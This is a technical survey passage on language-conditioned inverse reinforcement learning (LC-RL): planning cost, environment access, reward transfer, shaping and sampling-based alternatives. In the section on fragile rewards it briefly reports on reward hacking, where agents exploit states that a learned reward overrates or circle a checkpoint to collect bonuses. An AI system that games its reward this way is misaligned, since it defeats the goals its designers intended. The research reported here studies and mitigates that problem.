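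A simulator that can only be restarted and a real robot both provide one outcome at a time, in the order in which things happen, so theory tends to treat them alike. In practice, restarting a program takes almost no effort, whereas in a real house somebody has to put the fruit bowl back. However, a simulator can be wrong. Yin and colleagues distinguish simulators that are the environment itself, as in chess, Go and video games, from simplified models of a real one, as in robotics and driving. The simulated houses of LC-RL are of the first kind. A floor plan of a real house gives the walls and doorways but not the chance that a wheel slips on the rug, so even a mapped building has only partly known dynamics.

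A learner that has only recorded data can't choose what to try. If nobody opened a particular door in the recordings, the learner can only guess what is behind it, perhaps based on other houses.

A program with stronger access to an environment can always imitate weaker access. If it has the full table of probabilities, it can draw random outcomes from it, and if it can be set to any state, it can choose to move only forward. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that imitating one run this way takes as many queries as the run has steps. Moerland and colleagues observe that stronger access is also harder to obtain, with full probabilities usually the hardest to get and live interaction available to anyone with a robot.

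More access to the environment doesn't guarantee that learning becomes feasible. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that has to find nearly the best policy in a fixed set, which may not contain an optimal one. They proved that local access is not enough in general to keep the number of samples manageable. Adding restarts from a well-spread range of states made the problem manageable for environments in which a few hidden states produce many different observations. They use "tractable" to describe the number of samples, while Fu and colleagues use it to describe computation. A problem can be tractable in the first sense and not the second, since a learner with the full table needs no samples but may still be unable to finish the calculation.

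### How the cost of exact planning grows

Suppose an environment has $N$ states and $M$ actions. Policy iteration, a standard exact method, repeats two steps. It evaluates the current policy by solving $N$ equations with $N$ unknowns, which takes on the order of $N^3$ operations, and then looks for a better action in each state, which takes on the order of $MN^2$ (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, one sweep of value iteration, which is related to Q-iteration but stores a single value per state, also takes on the order of $MN^2$ operations, or fewer if each action has few possible outcomes.

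The amount of computation is polynomial in the number of states, which computer scientists usually consider efficient. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. In a house laid out as a grid of 50 by 50 squares, a robot can be on any of 2,500 squares with any of four headings, which makes 10,000 states. Each movable object multiplies this number by the number of places it can be.

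| What can move besides the robot | Calculation | States |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2{,}500 \times 4$ | 10,000 |
| One object, in either of two places or held | $10{,}000 \times 3$ | 30,000 |
| One object, in any square or held | $10{,}000 \times 2{,}501$ | 25 million |
| Two objects, each in any square or held | $10{,}000 \times 2{,}501^2$ | 63 billion |
| Five objects, each in any square or held | $10{,}000 \times 2{,}501^5$ | about $10^{21}$ |

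LC-RL used the arrangement in the second row. Fu and colleagues allowed only one movable object per task and only two locations for it, explicitly to limit the size of the state space. In this example, letting that object lie anywhere would multiply the number of states by more than 800. With five such objects, a computer that processed a billion states per second would need about 31,000 years for one sweep through the states, and LC-RL would need many sweeps after each update to the reward.

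The discount factor also affects how many sweeps value iteration needs. Each sweep is guaranteed only to shrink the remaining error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 sweeps are enough to bring the error down to 1% of its starting value. With LC-RL's 0.99, guaranteeing the same reduction takes about 460 sweeps, because rewards much further in the future still matter.

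Better computers and algorithms have moved the boundary somewhat. *Inside madupite* (Gargiani, Sieber and colleagues, 2025) describes software that divides the work of computing an exact solution among many machines. It handles environments with millions of states, even with discount factors close to 1. The 50 by 50 house with one object that can lie anywhere is roughly at that scale, but with two such objects it is far beyond it. LC-RL also has to solve a new problem after every update, whereas Gargiani and colleagues solve a given problem once. They argue that exact solutions are still worth the effort because it is difficult to tell how far the result of approximate reinforcement learning is from the best policy.

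The counts apply to a planner that lists every arrangement of the house separately. *AI Planning* (2024) describes a form of access even stronger than a full table, in which the agent also has a structured description of the environment. A planner could use such a description to move the cup and the vase one at a time, since they don't affect each other. People tidy rooms without considering $10^{21}$ arrangements. But a single good plan isn't enough for LC-RL, because its gradient depends on how often the predicted behaviour visits each state. A large environment may therefore be easy to act in but too large for exact reward learning.

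Whether planning is tractable depends on the number of states, not the number of possible images. LC-RL's robot sees four images of 32 by 24 pixels, in which each pixel has one of 61 labels, such as "bed" or "wall". More than $10^{5{,}000}$ combinations are possible, but the planner only needs the view from each state that exists. This is why Fu and colleagues could use images in a tabular environment.

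### Where LC-RL's computing time went

Fu and colleagues say the computation required for Q-iteration grows with the cube of the number of states, so going from 10,000 to 30,000 states would take 27 times as much computation. But most of their program's running time went to evaluating the reward network and computing its gradients for every state and action.

The structure of the houses probably explains part of this, because a robot on a grid can reach only a few squares in one move. If each action has one outcome, a sweep over 30,000 states and four actions takes roughly 120,000 simple steps, instead of the 3.6 billion given by the general formula $MN^2$. Even 460 such sweeps take only 55 million steps. Evaluating the reward for each state takes far more computation than a few additions, because a neural network has to process four images.

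Much of that computation was repeated. The planner has to treat "robot in the living room, cup in the kitchen" and "robot in the living room, cup in the bathroom" as different states because they call for different routes. But the robot sees the same living room in both cases, so the reward network returns the same score. Fu and colleagues therefore stored, or *cached*, the computation for each view and reused it whenever the view came up again. This made the reward computation 10 to 100 times faster, depending on the environment.

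The 50 by 50 house shows how savings of this size can arise. The robot's four pictures always face the four compass directions, so the view from a square is the same for all four headings. From most squares, the object is out of sight, so its location doesn't change the view either. The 30,000 states would then have little more than 2,500 distinct views, a saving of nearly twelve times.

Caching made larger houses feasible, but the planner still has to keep a separate value for every state, even when states look identical, because the best action depends on where the cup is. With five freely movable objects, the network might need to score relatively few views, but Q-iteration would still have to process $10^{21}$ states.

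### Cases that meet only one condition

Environments with known dynamics can be too large to list, and small environments can be unknown.

| | Few enough states to list | Too many states to list |
|---|---|---|
| Known dynamics | LC-RL's grid houses | Go; a single reply from a language model |
| Unknown dynamics | An unmapped corridor | A busy kitchen; a conversation with a person |

**Go.** *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that the rules of chess and Go directly provide a model of the game. From any position, a program can work out exactly what board a move will produce. But each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows about $10^{172}$ arrangements, not all of them legal. That is too many for exact planning. Moerland and colleagues list AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, as a combination of a known model with a learned solution.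 It uses the rules to look ahead from the current position and a neural network to judge positions it can't examine further. The rules don't determine which moves the opponent will make, but a program can handle this by choosing moves for both players.

An unmapped corridor of 20 squares with four headings has only 80 states, so a robot could plan exactly almost instantly if it had the transition probabilities. It first has to learn which squares are blocked and how often its moves fail, and a faster computer would not help with that. A person with a floor plan could supply most of this information in a few minutes. Otherwise the robot has to collect it by moving around, which is practical here because there are only 320 combinations of state and action to test.

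**Text generation.** A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat this as a decision process in which the state is all the text so far and an action is the choice of the next token. The dynamics are

$$
f(s,a) = s \mid a ,
$$

where the bar means that the program appends token $a$ to text $s$. Nothing is random about this step and nobody has to measure it. Recent work uses the same description, including *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), which calls the transitions deterministic and adds a final state that the process enters when the model ends its reply.

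The states, however, are too numerous to enumerate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical vocabulary sizes as 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Even the smaller vocabulary allows about $10^{450}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the normalising sum of maximum-entropy IRL would need a term for each.

Rafailov and colleagues show how known dynamics can help even when that sum is out of reach. They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices between two replies. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the model before this training, $\pi^*$ the best model for some reward, and $\beta$ a number that sets how strongly training discourages departures from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each token leads to exactly one next state, so the soft values of the intermediate states cancel when the rewards are added up:

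$$
\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .
$$

Only $V^*(s_0)$, the soft value of the prompt, would require a sum over all possible replies. It is the same for any two replies to the same prompt, so it cancels when the learner compares them. As in the ranking method T-REX, the learner avoids the sum but needs somebody to supply the comparisons.

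Known dynamics also let a language model look ahead while writing. Rafailov and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts instead of one. When GPT-4 judged summaries of 256 Reddit posts, keeping five improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15% over keeping one. Searching more widely made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. They interpret this as over-optimisation, in which the search finds texts that the learned reward overrates, which can happen even when the dynamics are known exactly.

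Text generation can be described as appending a token only while the model is the only writer. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explicitly limits its version to one turn between user and model. If the model asks a question and waits for the answer, the next state contains the person's words, which no rule for appending tokens can predict. The same is true when a model queries a search engine and receives a page. Rafailov and colleagues list multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents among future directions for their work.

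Tools vary in how much of the dynamics they make unknown. A calculator always gives the same answer to the same input, so a program can treat it as part of the known rule. Code running in a sealed test environment may behave like a simulator with local access if the program can save the environment's state and return to it. A live website changes between visits, and a person can't be reset to an earlier point in the conversation, so both offer only live interaction (see the first table), plus any existing recordings.

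If a task consists of a single choice, the dynamics hardly matter, because no later decision depends on the result. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) built such a task, called FlightPref, in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. One person sees a set of preferences hidden from a second person, the booking assistant, and describes the best of three flights to them. Each flight has a list $\phi$ of eight features, such as price and carrier, and its reward is the weighted sum $\theta^{\mathsf T}\phi$, where $\theta$ holds the preferences. Given $\theta$, planning means computing three rewards and picking the largest. A list of 1,000 flights would require 1,000 rewards, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of flights, with no sequences of choices to search.

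Without planning, the difficulty lies in interpreting the language. Someone who says "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may prefer JetBlue in general, or may only be using the name to identify one flight. Lin and colleagues modelled a speaker who partly wants the listener to pick the right flight now and partly wants to describe preferences that will be useful later. The preferences inferred by the full model selected the best of three new flights 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that learned only from which flight the speaker meant, and a third for random guessing. Lin and colleagues consider the second version representative of earlier methods such as LC-RL, which infer rewards from actions alone.

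FlightPref still has a normalising sum too large to compute, but over sentences instead of routes. To measure how informative a remark is, the model has to compare it with everything else the speaker could have said. Nobody can list all possible sentences, so Lin and colleagues approximated the sum with a fixed set of short remarks from their training data.

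## Whether the restriction also applies when the reward is used

Fu and colleagues argue that LC-RL needs known dynamics only during training. The reward network takes only the robot's pictures and the command as input, so a robot in an unmapped house can still compute the reward at its current position. It can then learn the task with any standard *model-free* algorithm, which learns by trial and error without a model of the dynamics. Fu and colleagues compare this to training a robot in a familiar laboratory and then using the reward elsewhere.

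Computing the reward doesn't require knowing the dynamics, but the robot also has to find behaviour that earns the reward, and it can't plan that behaviour without knowing the dynamics. Fu and colleagues tested their rewards with a planner and with trial and error, and got very different results.

### Success with exact planning

Fu and colleagues ran the experiments in houses from SUNCG, a collection of simulated 3D interiors. They built 697 navigation tasks ("go to X") and 716 pick-and-place tasks ("move X to Y"). Of these 1,413 tasks, 1,004 were for training, 236 tested new combinations of objects and places in the training houses, and 173 were in houses that the network had never seen.

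The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when a planner with the full dynamics chose actions using each learned reward. The cloned policy has no reward, so it chose actions directly.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 |
| Policy cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
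| Regression on true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

Regression fits the reward network directly to the true rewards. Nobody would have these in practice, so Fu and colleagues use the result as an upper bound. Even this network failed on about a third of the tasks in new houses, so recognising the right goal in unfamiliar rooms was hard regardless of how the reward was learned. On pick-and-place tasks, LC-RL also tended to reward the robot for reaching the destination even if it hadn't put the object down. Some commands were ambiguous because a house might contain two beds.

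GAIL-Exact and AGILE both train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the examples, and use its output as the reward. GAIL-Exact matched LC-RL on the training tasks but did worse in new houses. The likely reason is that a fully trained discriminator contains no information about the goal. As Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it outputs 0.5 for every state and action, because by then the agent behaves exactly like the demonstrator.

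AGILE, a 2018 method by Bahdanau and colleagues, learned by trial and error, whereas GAIL-Exact used dynamic programming. AGILE completed none of the pick-and-place tasks. The two methods differ in other ways, but Fu and colleagues attribute much of the performance gap to AGILE's lack of an exact solver during training. This supports their decision to train where the dynamics were known.

The policy-cloning network succeeded on only 8.5% of tasks in new houses, even though it learned from the exact optimal action probabilities, which contain more information than LC-RL's ten demonstrations per task. But it had to choose each action from the command, the current pictures, the robot's heading and whether the robot was holding the object, whereas LC-RL's planner had the complete dynamics of each new house. LC-RL's 36.4% therefore measures how well the reward transfers, and we should not expect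 a robot without a floor plan to match it.

### The same rewards with trial and error

To test the learned reward without known dynamics, Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with DQN (deep Q-network), a model-free algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate Q-values from the agent's experience. The agent explored by the *epsilon-greedy* rule, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes takes a random one. It received its position, its heading and whether it was holding an object, so it didn't have to infer its position from images. In this respect, the test was easier than real use.

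| Reward | How the agent found its behaviour | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | Exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Regression | Exact planning | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

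Without the dynamics, LC-RL's success rate on the training tasks fell from 66.9% to 8.0%. Its success rate in new houses was also 8.0%, about the same as that of the cloned policy, which could act there immediately.

DQN did just as poorly with the regressed reward, which a planner could use to complete 86.1% of the training tasks, so a bad reward can't explain the whole drop in performance. The problem is exploration. The agent seldom reaches the goal by chance, and until it does, it has nothing to learn from. If the goal is ten actions away and only one sequence leads there, an agent that picks randomly among four actions has a $1/4^{10}$ chance, or about one in a million, of taking it. Real houses offer more than one route, but Fu and colleagues still describe a random policy's chance of receiving any reward as tiny. The 8% of tasks that DQN did complete probably had goals close to the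 start.

*Reward shaping* is a common remedy. It adds intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards a distant goal. Badly chosen bonuses can change what the agent ends up wanting, as when it circles a checkpoint to collect the same bonus repeatedly. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping that avoids this. It assigns each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the agent for changes in potential:

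$$
\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) .
$$

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel in pairs. The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ paid on the first step cancels the discounted $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ charged on the next, and so on:

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0) .
$$

Only the starting state's potential remains, and it is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that single steps around a loop can still earn positive bonuses, but that no policy can raise its discounted total by looping.

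Fu and colleagues used the optimal value function as the potential. With a true reward of 10 and $\gamma = 0.99$, a state $d$ steps from the goal has a potential of $10 \times 0.99^d$. A step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of zero. Ten steps from the goal, standing still earns $-0.09$ and a step in the wrong direction earns $-0.18$. The agent therefore finds out after every action whether it chose well, without first having to reach the goal by chance. But computing this potential means solving the task, which requires the full dynamics. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this and include the test only to show how hard the learning problem is even when the reward is right.

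With shaping, DQN's success rate on the training tasks rose to 54.7% with the regressed reward but only to 12.9% with the LC-RL reward. Poor exploration affects both, so most of the remaining gap must come from the rewards themselves. Fu and colleagues plotted rewards learned by IRL and found them noisy, with small rewards in places unrelated to the task.

A planner can still choose the right goal when a learned reward contains small errors. Suppose the reward gives 10 for reaching a fruit bowl ten steps away, but also mistakenly gives 0.1 for every step spent beside a certain sofa. After discounting, thirty steps beside the sofa are worth about 2.6 and the bowl is worth 9.0, so a planner sends the robot to the bowl. An agent that has never reached the bowl has found nothing better than the sofa, so it learns to stay there. Shaping may not be enough to move it, because the 0.1 reward from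 the sofa slightly exceeds the 0.09 penalty for standing still.

IRL leaves these errors in place because it corrects a reward only where the predicted visits differ from the demonstrated ones. The sofa's 0.1 hardly changes the best route, so it produces almost no gradient. Regression compares the network's score with the true reward in every state, so it can remove the error directly.

The results in new houses also suggest that the learner was the main obstacle. With exact planning, both rewards did much worse in new houses than on the training tasks, but with DQN they did no worse. With shaping, the regressed reward reached 57.5% in new houses, not far below the 65.7% reached with exact planning.

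Epsilon-greedy exploration is a basic method, and Fu and colleagues expected better exploration to close much of the gap. Yin and colleagues' Deep Sea experiments show how much exploration can matter, although their agents could return to earlier states, which a robot in a real house can't do. Guidance could also come from the instruction itself. *Reward-Zero* (2026) builds a guiding reward from language embeddings, numerical codes for the meaning of text. It reports faster and more stable learning on simulated robot tasks than standard methods and common forms of shaping. Unlike a bonus based on a potential, however, a guiding reward can change which policy is best.

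### When a reward stays correct under new dynamics

Better exploration would not help if the learned reward were wrong for the new house. The mathematics of shaping also explains how this can happen. A reward and its shaped version produce the same behaviour, so we can't tell from demonstrations which one the demonstrator had. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that shaping lowers the soft Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the action probabilities stay the same even for the slightly random demonstrator of maximum-entropy IRL.

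A shaped reward is harmless in a new environment if it uses the state that the agent actually reaches. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping in this form preserves the optimal policies whatever the dynamics, provided that the discount factor is the same. The danger comes from rewards that depend on the state and the action only. If action $a$ always leads from $s$ to $T(s,a)$, such a reward can contain the shaping term

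$$
\gamma\,\Phi\bigl(T(s,a)\bigr) - \Phi(s) ,
$$

which has the old dynamics built into it. When the same action leads somewhere else, the terms no longer cancel.

In the three-cell corridor from the earlier example, the demonstrator receives 2 for ending in the right cell and 0 for the left, moves succeed with probability 0.8, and the demonstrator chooses right 76.9% of the time. A reward of 1.6 for choosing right and 0.4 for choosing left, wherever the agent ends up, explains these choices equally well. If the controls are then reversed, an agent with the reward for cells usually chooses left and still ends in the right cell 66.1% of the time. An agent with the reward for actions, which is really a policy in the form of a reward, still usually chooses right and ends in the right cell only 33.9% of the time.

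Fu, Luo and Levine proposed to avoid this by making the learned reward depend only on the state. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, a learned reward that explains the demonstrations differs from it by at most a constant. The learned reward is then correct under any dynamics.

The proof starts from the fact that two rewards with the same optimal policy must differ by $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')] - f(s)$ for some function $f$, where the average is over the next state $s'$. If neither reward depends on the action, this difference can't either, so the average of $f$ must be the same whichever action the agent takes. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. When all the states are linked, the equal averages force $f$ to be constant. An environment meets this condition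 if the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

They also proved a converse: a reward that remains correct under all dynamics must depend on the state alone.

Their experiments tested this without giving the learner the dynamics. In one, an agent had to find its way through a small maze after the researchers had moved a wall. The agent reached the goal consistently only with the state-only version of their method, adversarial IRL. The other learned rewards encouraged it to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it turned round to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A copied policy scored $-58.8$ and didn't move forward. Training directly on the true reward gave 315.5,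 so the learned reward transferred only in part. Restricting the reward to states can lower the score when the environment stays the same. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8.

LC-RL's formula allows the reward to depend on the action, but the network that Fu and colleagues describe takes only the pictures and the command as input. The learned reward is therefore close to state-only, which should have helped LC-RL in new houses. The network also can't reward the act of putting an object down, only the view afterwards, and this may have contributed to LC-RL's mistakes on pick-and-place tasks. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that LC-RL's rewards transfer, because it concerns the same states under different dynamics, and a new house also brings new views, to which the network can assign the wrong reward.

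### Demonstrations from more than one environment

A learner can still identify a reward that depends on actions if it sees demonstrations under different dynamics, because a shaping term that fits one environment may not fit another. The earlier result was that two sufficiently different environments are enough, but it assumes that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that this result can fail when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations.

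Their counterexample has two states, 0 and 1, and a demonstrator who wants to be in state 1. In both training environments, actions have almost no influence on the next state, so the demonstrator acts almost at random. A learner could infer exactly the opposite reward, and the demonstrator's behavior would still look nearly optimal for it. In a new environment where actions do affect the next state, an agent with this reward would usually leave state 1 as soon as it could. The two training environments barely satisfy the earlier condition.

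Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replaced this yes-or-no condition with an angle $\theta$, which measures how much the undetectable shaping terms of two environments differ. Their bound on the loss in any new environment is proportional to

$$
\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)} ,
$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the demonstrators appear to fall short of optimal under the learned reward. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. Demonstrations from a single environment also allow transfer, but only to environments with similar dynamics. In a simulated grid with a north wind for one demonstrator and an east wind for the other, stronger winds made the environments more different, and the learned rewards transferred better to a grid with a south wind. These experiments used between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each demonstrator, compared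 with LC-RL's ten per task.

If demonstrations are hard to collect, it matters which environments they are collected in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared ways of choosing them, using randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, each method's reward or policy was tested in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss compared with the optimal policy, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "evenly varied" sets, the training environments were all about equally different from one another, while the "unevenly varied" sets included some near-duplicates and some outliers.

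| Source of the demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, IRL | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copied policy | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Ten environments in rotation, IRL | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Ten environments, most informative next, IRL | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from one environment, the learned reward did worse than the copied policy, which is evidence against the assumption that rewards always transfer better than policies. The learned reward did better when the demonstrations came from several environments, though in the uneven sets its advantage was large only when the learner could choose among them. LC-RL may have benefited similarly, because it trained a single reward on many layouts.

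In a further test with 100 small mazes, the learner often requested demonstrations in mazes where walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator who can't reach any goal wanders evenly through the open squares, which shows that those squares are all worth the same. Such evidence could help remove the kind of noise that misled DQN in LC-RL's houses. But the method must compute an optimal policy for each environment, and the experiments used only environments small enough to solve exactly.

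### New learners and unfamiliar objects

Even where the dynamics stay the same, a learned reward can fail when a new agent uses it. Researchers have often judged a learned reward by the policy trained alongside it. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward that looks good by this measure can still fail to train a new policy from scratch. They studied rewards learned from people's preferences, in both tabular and continuous environments, and found that the design of the reward model and the mix of recordings in the data can affect how severe these failures are.

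*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, with new policies trained on its repaired rewards coming close to optimal in simulations of traffic control, blood-glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance worsened when training ran for many more steps than it had during reward learning. Longer training gives an agent more chances to find states where the reward is too high.

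Regression on true rewards is not a complete safeguard either. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined networks trained this way on simple grids and Atari games, and found that they often relied on features that were only correlated with reward in the training data. Adding an extra goal block to one environment distorted the network's scores, but the resulting policy was still good. Other changes could have made the same reward fail completely.

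*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) tries to apply a fixed reward to objects absent from training. In its example, a robot that has learned from demonstrations to pack a paintbrush encounters modelling clay. A language model first compares the demonstrations with other trajectories and describes the person's intent in words, such as "pack art supplies". At test time, the language model identifies which new objects are relevant to that intent. The system then treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and applies the original reward, which it learned by maximum-entropy IRL.

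Amin and colleagues tested this on four tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects. They measured how often the reward picked the trajectory a person would prefer from a pair. The system improved on the next best method by 20% on the two harder tasks, packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on the two easier ones. Matching objects by appearance or name led to mistakes such as treating a toothbrush as a paintbrush.

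The system addresses only part of LC-RL's problem in new houses. It infers the intent from demonstrations rather than from an instruction, and it receives the objects' identities as text. The main tests also supplied finished trajectories for the reward to rank. On a real robot arm, the reward was likewise used to choose among four trajectories the arm could already carry out, so the robot never had to find a good one by exploring.

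*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) took rewards that AI models had written for a simulated body walking on flat ground and reused them, unchanged, on other terrains and for other body shapes. The rewards still worked, with a moderate loss of performance on rough ground.

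## Replacing exact planning with trial and error

LC-RL needs the dynamics because its planner calculates how an agent with the current reward would behave. A learner can instead let such an agent act in the environment and record where it goes, so nobody has to specify the consequences of each action. Roboticists were doing this before LC-RL, and several groups have applied the idea to instructions. It replaces an exact calculation with an estimate whose accuracy is limited by the agent's experience.

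### Estimating the normalising sum

The normalising sum $Z_\theta$ adds up the weights of all possible trajectories. *Importance sampling* estimates it from the few that an agent has tried. If the agent's policy produces trajectory $\tau_j$ with probability $q(\tau_j)$, the estimate from $M$ trajectories is

$$
Z_\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)} .
$$

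Dividing by $q$ corrects for the agent's habits. A trajectory that it produces twice as often counts half as much each time.

Suppose a robot in a hallway walks through one of ten doors. The room behind one door has a reward of 3 and the other rooms have none, so the true sum is $e^3 + 9$, about 29.1. If the robot picks a door at random on each of five walks, it has a 59% chance of never finding the good room, in which case its estimate is 10. If it finds the room once, the estimate is 48.2. Over many repetitions the estimates average 29.1, but any single one is far off.

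Now suppose the robot picks the good door 69.1% of the time and each of the others 3.4% of the time. Every walk then contributes the same amount, 29.1, so one walk gives the exact answer. An agent that follows the maximum-entropy model for this reward would choose doors with these probabilities. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) gives the general rule that the best sampling distribution is proportional to the exponentiated reward, and for the true reward it is the distribution of the demonstrations. Finding this policy is the planning problem, so a learner can't begin with it, but it can begin with a poor policy and improve it.

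Random outcomes don't prevent the calculation. The probability of a trajectory includes the probability of every transition in it, such as the 0.8 chance that a move succeeds. The same factors appear in the weight that the 2008 formula gives the trajectory, so they cancel:

$$
\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)} = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)} .
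$$

The learner has the probabilities of its own actions, so it can compute the right-hand side without the 0.8. This cancellation removes the need for known dynamics. However, the estimate still has the 2008 formula's mistake about chance, which makes lucky outcomes look too probable.

### Guided cost learning on a real robot

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, turned importance sampling into a method that a physical robot could use. (A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.) Earlier sampling methods drew their trajectories from a fixed distribution, either uniform or close to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning improves the sampling policy as the reward changes. Each round has three steps:

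1. The robot makes a few attempts with its current policy.
2. The learner adds these to all its earlier attempts and updates the reward. It raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the attempts, in proportion to their importance weights.
3. The policy takes a limited step towards higher reward.

LC-RL solves an entire planning problem within each reward update. Finn and colleagues did the reverse, updating the reward during the search for a policy. They explain that the older approach requires "perfect knowledge of the system dynamics" and an efficient solver, neither of which is available for robots with complex dynamics.

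Their policy step does use a model, but a simple one that the robot learns from its latest attempts. The learner fits a linear approximation of how the arm moves at each moment, plans with it, and limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one, so the model only has to be accurate near the robot's recent path.

In a test with a known answer, Finn and colleagues found that the method failed to recover a good cost without the importance weights, which some earlier researchers had suggested leaving out. The team also had to include demonstrations among the sampled trajectories when batches were small. Otherwise, the learner could often improve its score without limit, because the estimate included no penalty for assigning a high reward to the demonstrated behaviour.

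The experiments tested the method on a PR2 robot, which had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds from one cup into another. A person guided the arm through each task 25 to 30 times. The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also works without known dynamics but doesn't adapt its sampling policy.

| Task | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, policy learned with the reward | Guided cost learning, new policy from the finished reward |
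|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |

The robot needed 90 attempts for the plate task, and 75 and 130 for two positions of the target cup, which is few enough for real hardware. The researchers had tried writing a cost function for the plate task by hand, but the resulting policy moved the robot so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

The pouring results are less encouraging for reusing the reward. With the cup in a new position, the robot succeeded most of the time if it kept learning the reward while it practised, but only a third of the time if it practised with a finished reward. Finn and colleagues attribute this to the samples, which cover only behaviour close to the demonstrations. The reward ranks the demonstrated motion above similar motions but may be wrong for others. They suggest keeping the policy and discarding the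 reward, which is reasonable for a robot with one task but would defeat the purpose of a language-conditioned reward.

The method also left the problem of learning from images unsolved. The reward network received the gripper's position and velocity and, for the pouring task, a few visual features that a separate network had extracted. When Finn and colleagues tried to learn the cost directly from pixels, too many different costs fitted the data.

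*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, still approximates the sum with samples from the current policy. According to the paper, earlier methods with deep networks needed many long demonstrations and many sampled trajectories to converge.

### From a sum to a classifier

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains a generator to produce imitations and a discriminator to distinguish them from real examples. In 2016 Ho and Ermon applied this to behaviour in generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The agent is the generator, and it earns reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as the demonstrator's. GAIL never estimates a normalising sum, but its fully trained discriminator outputs 0.5 for every action, so it provides no reward to use in a new house.

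Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, gives the discriminator a particular form so that a reward remains when training ends. Fu, Luo and Levine define it as

$$
D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a\mid s)} ,
$$

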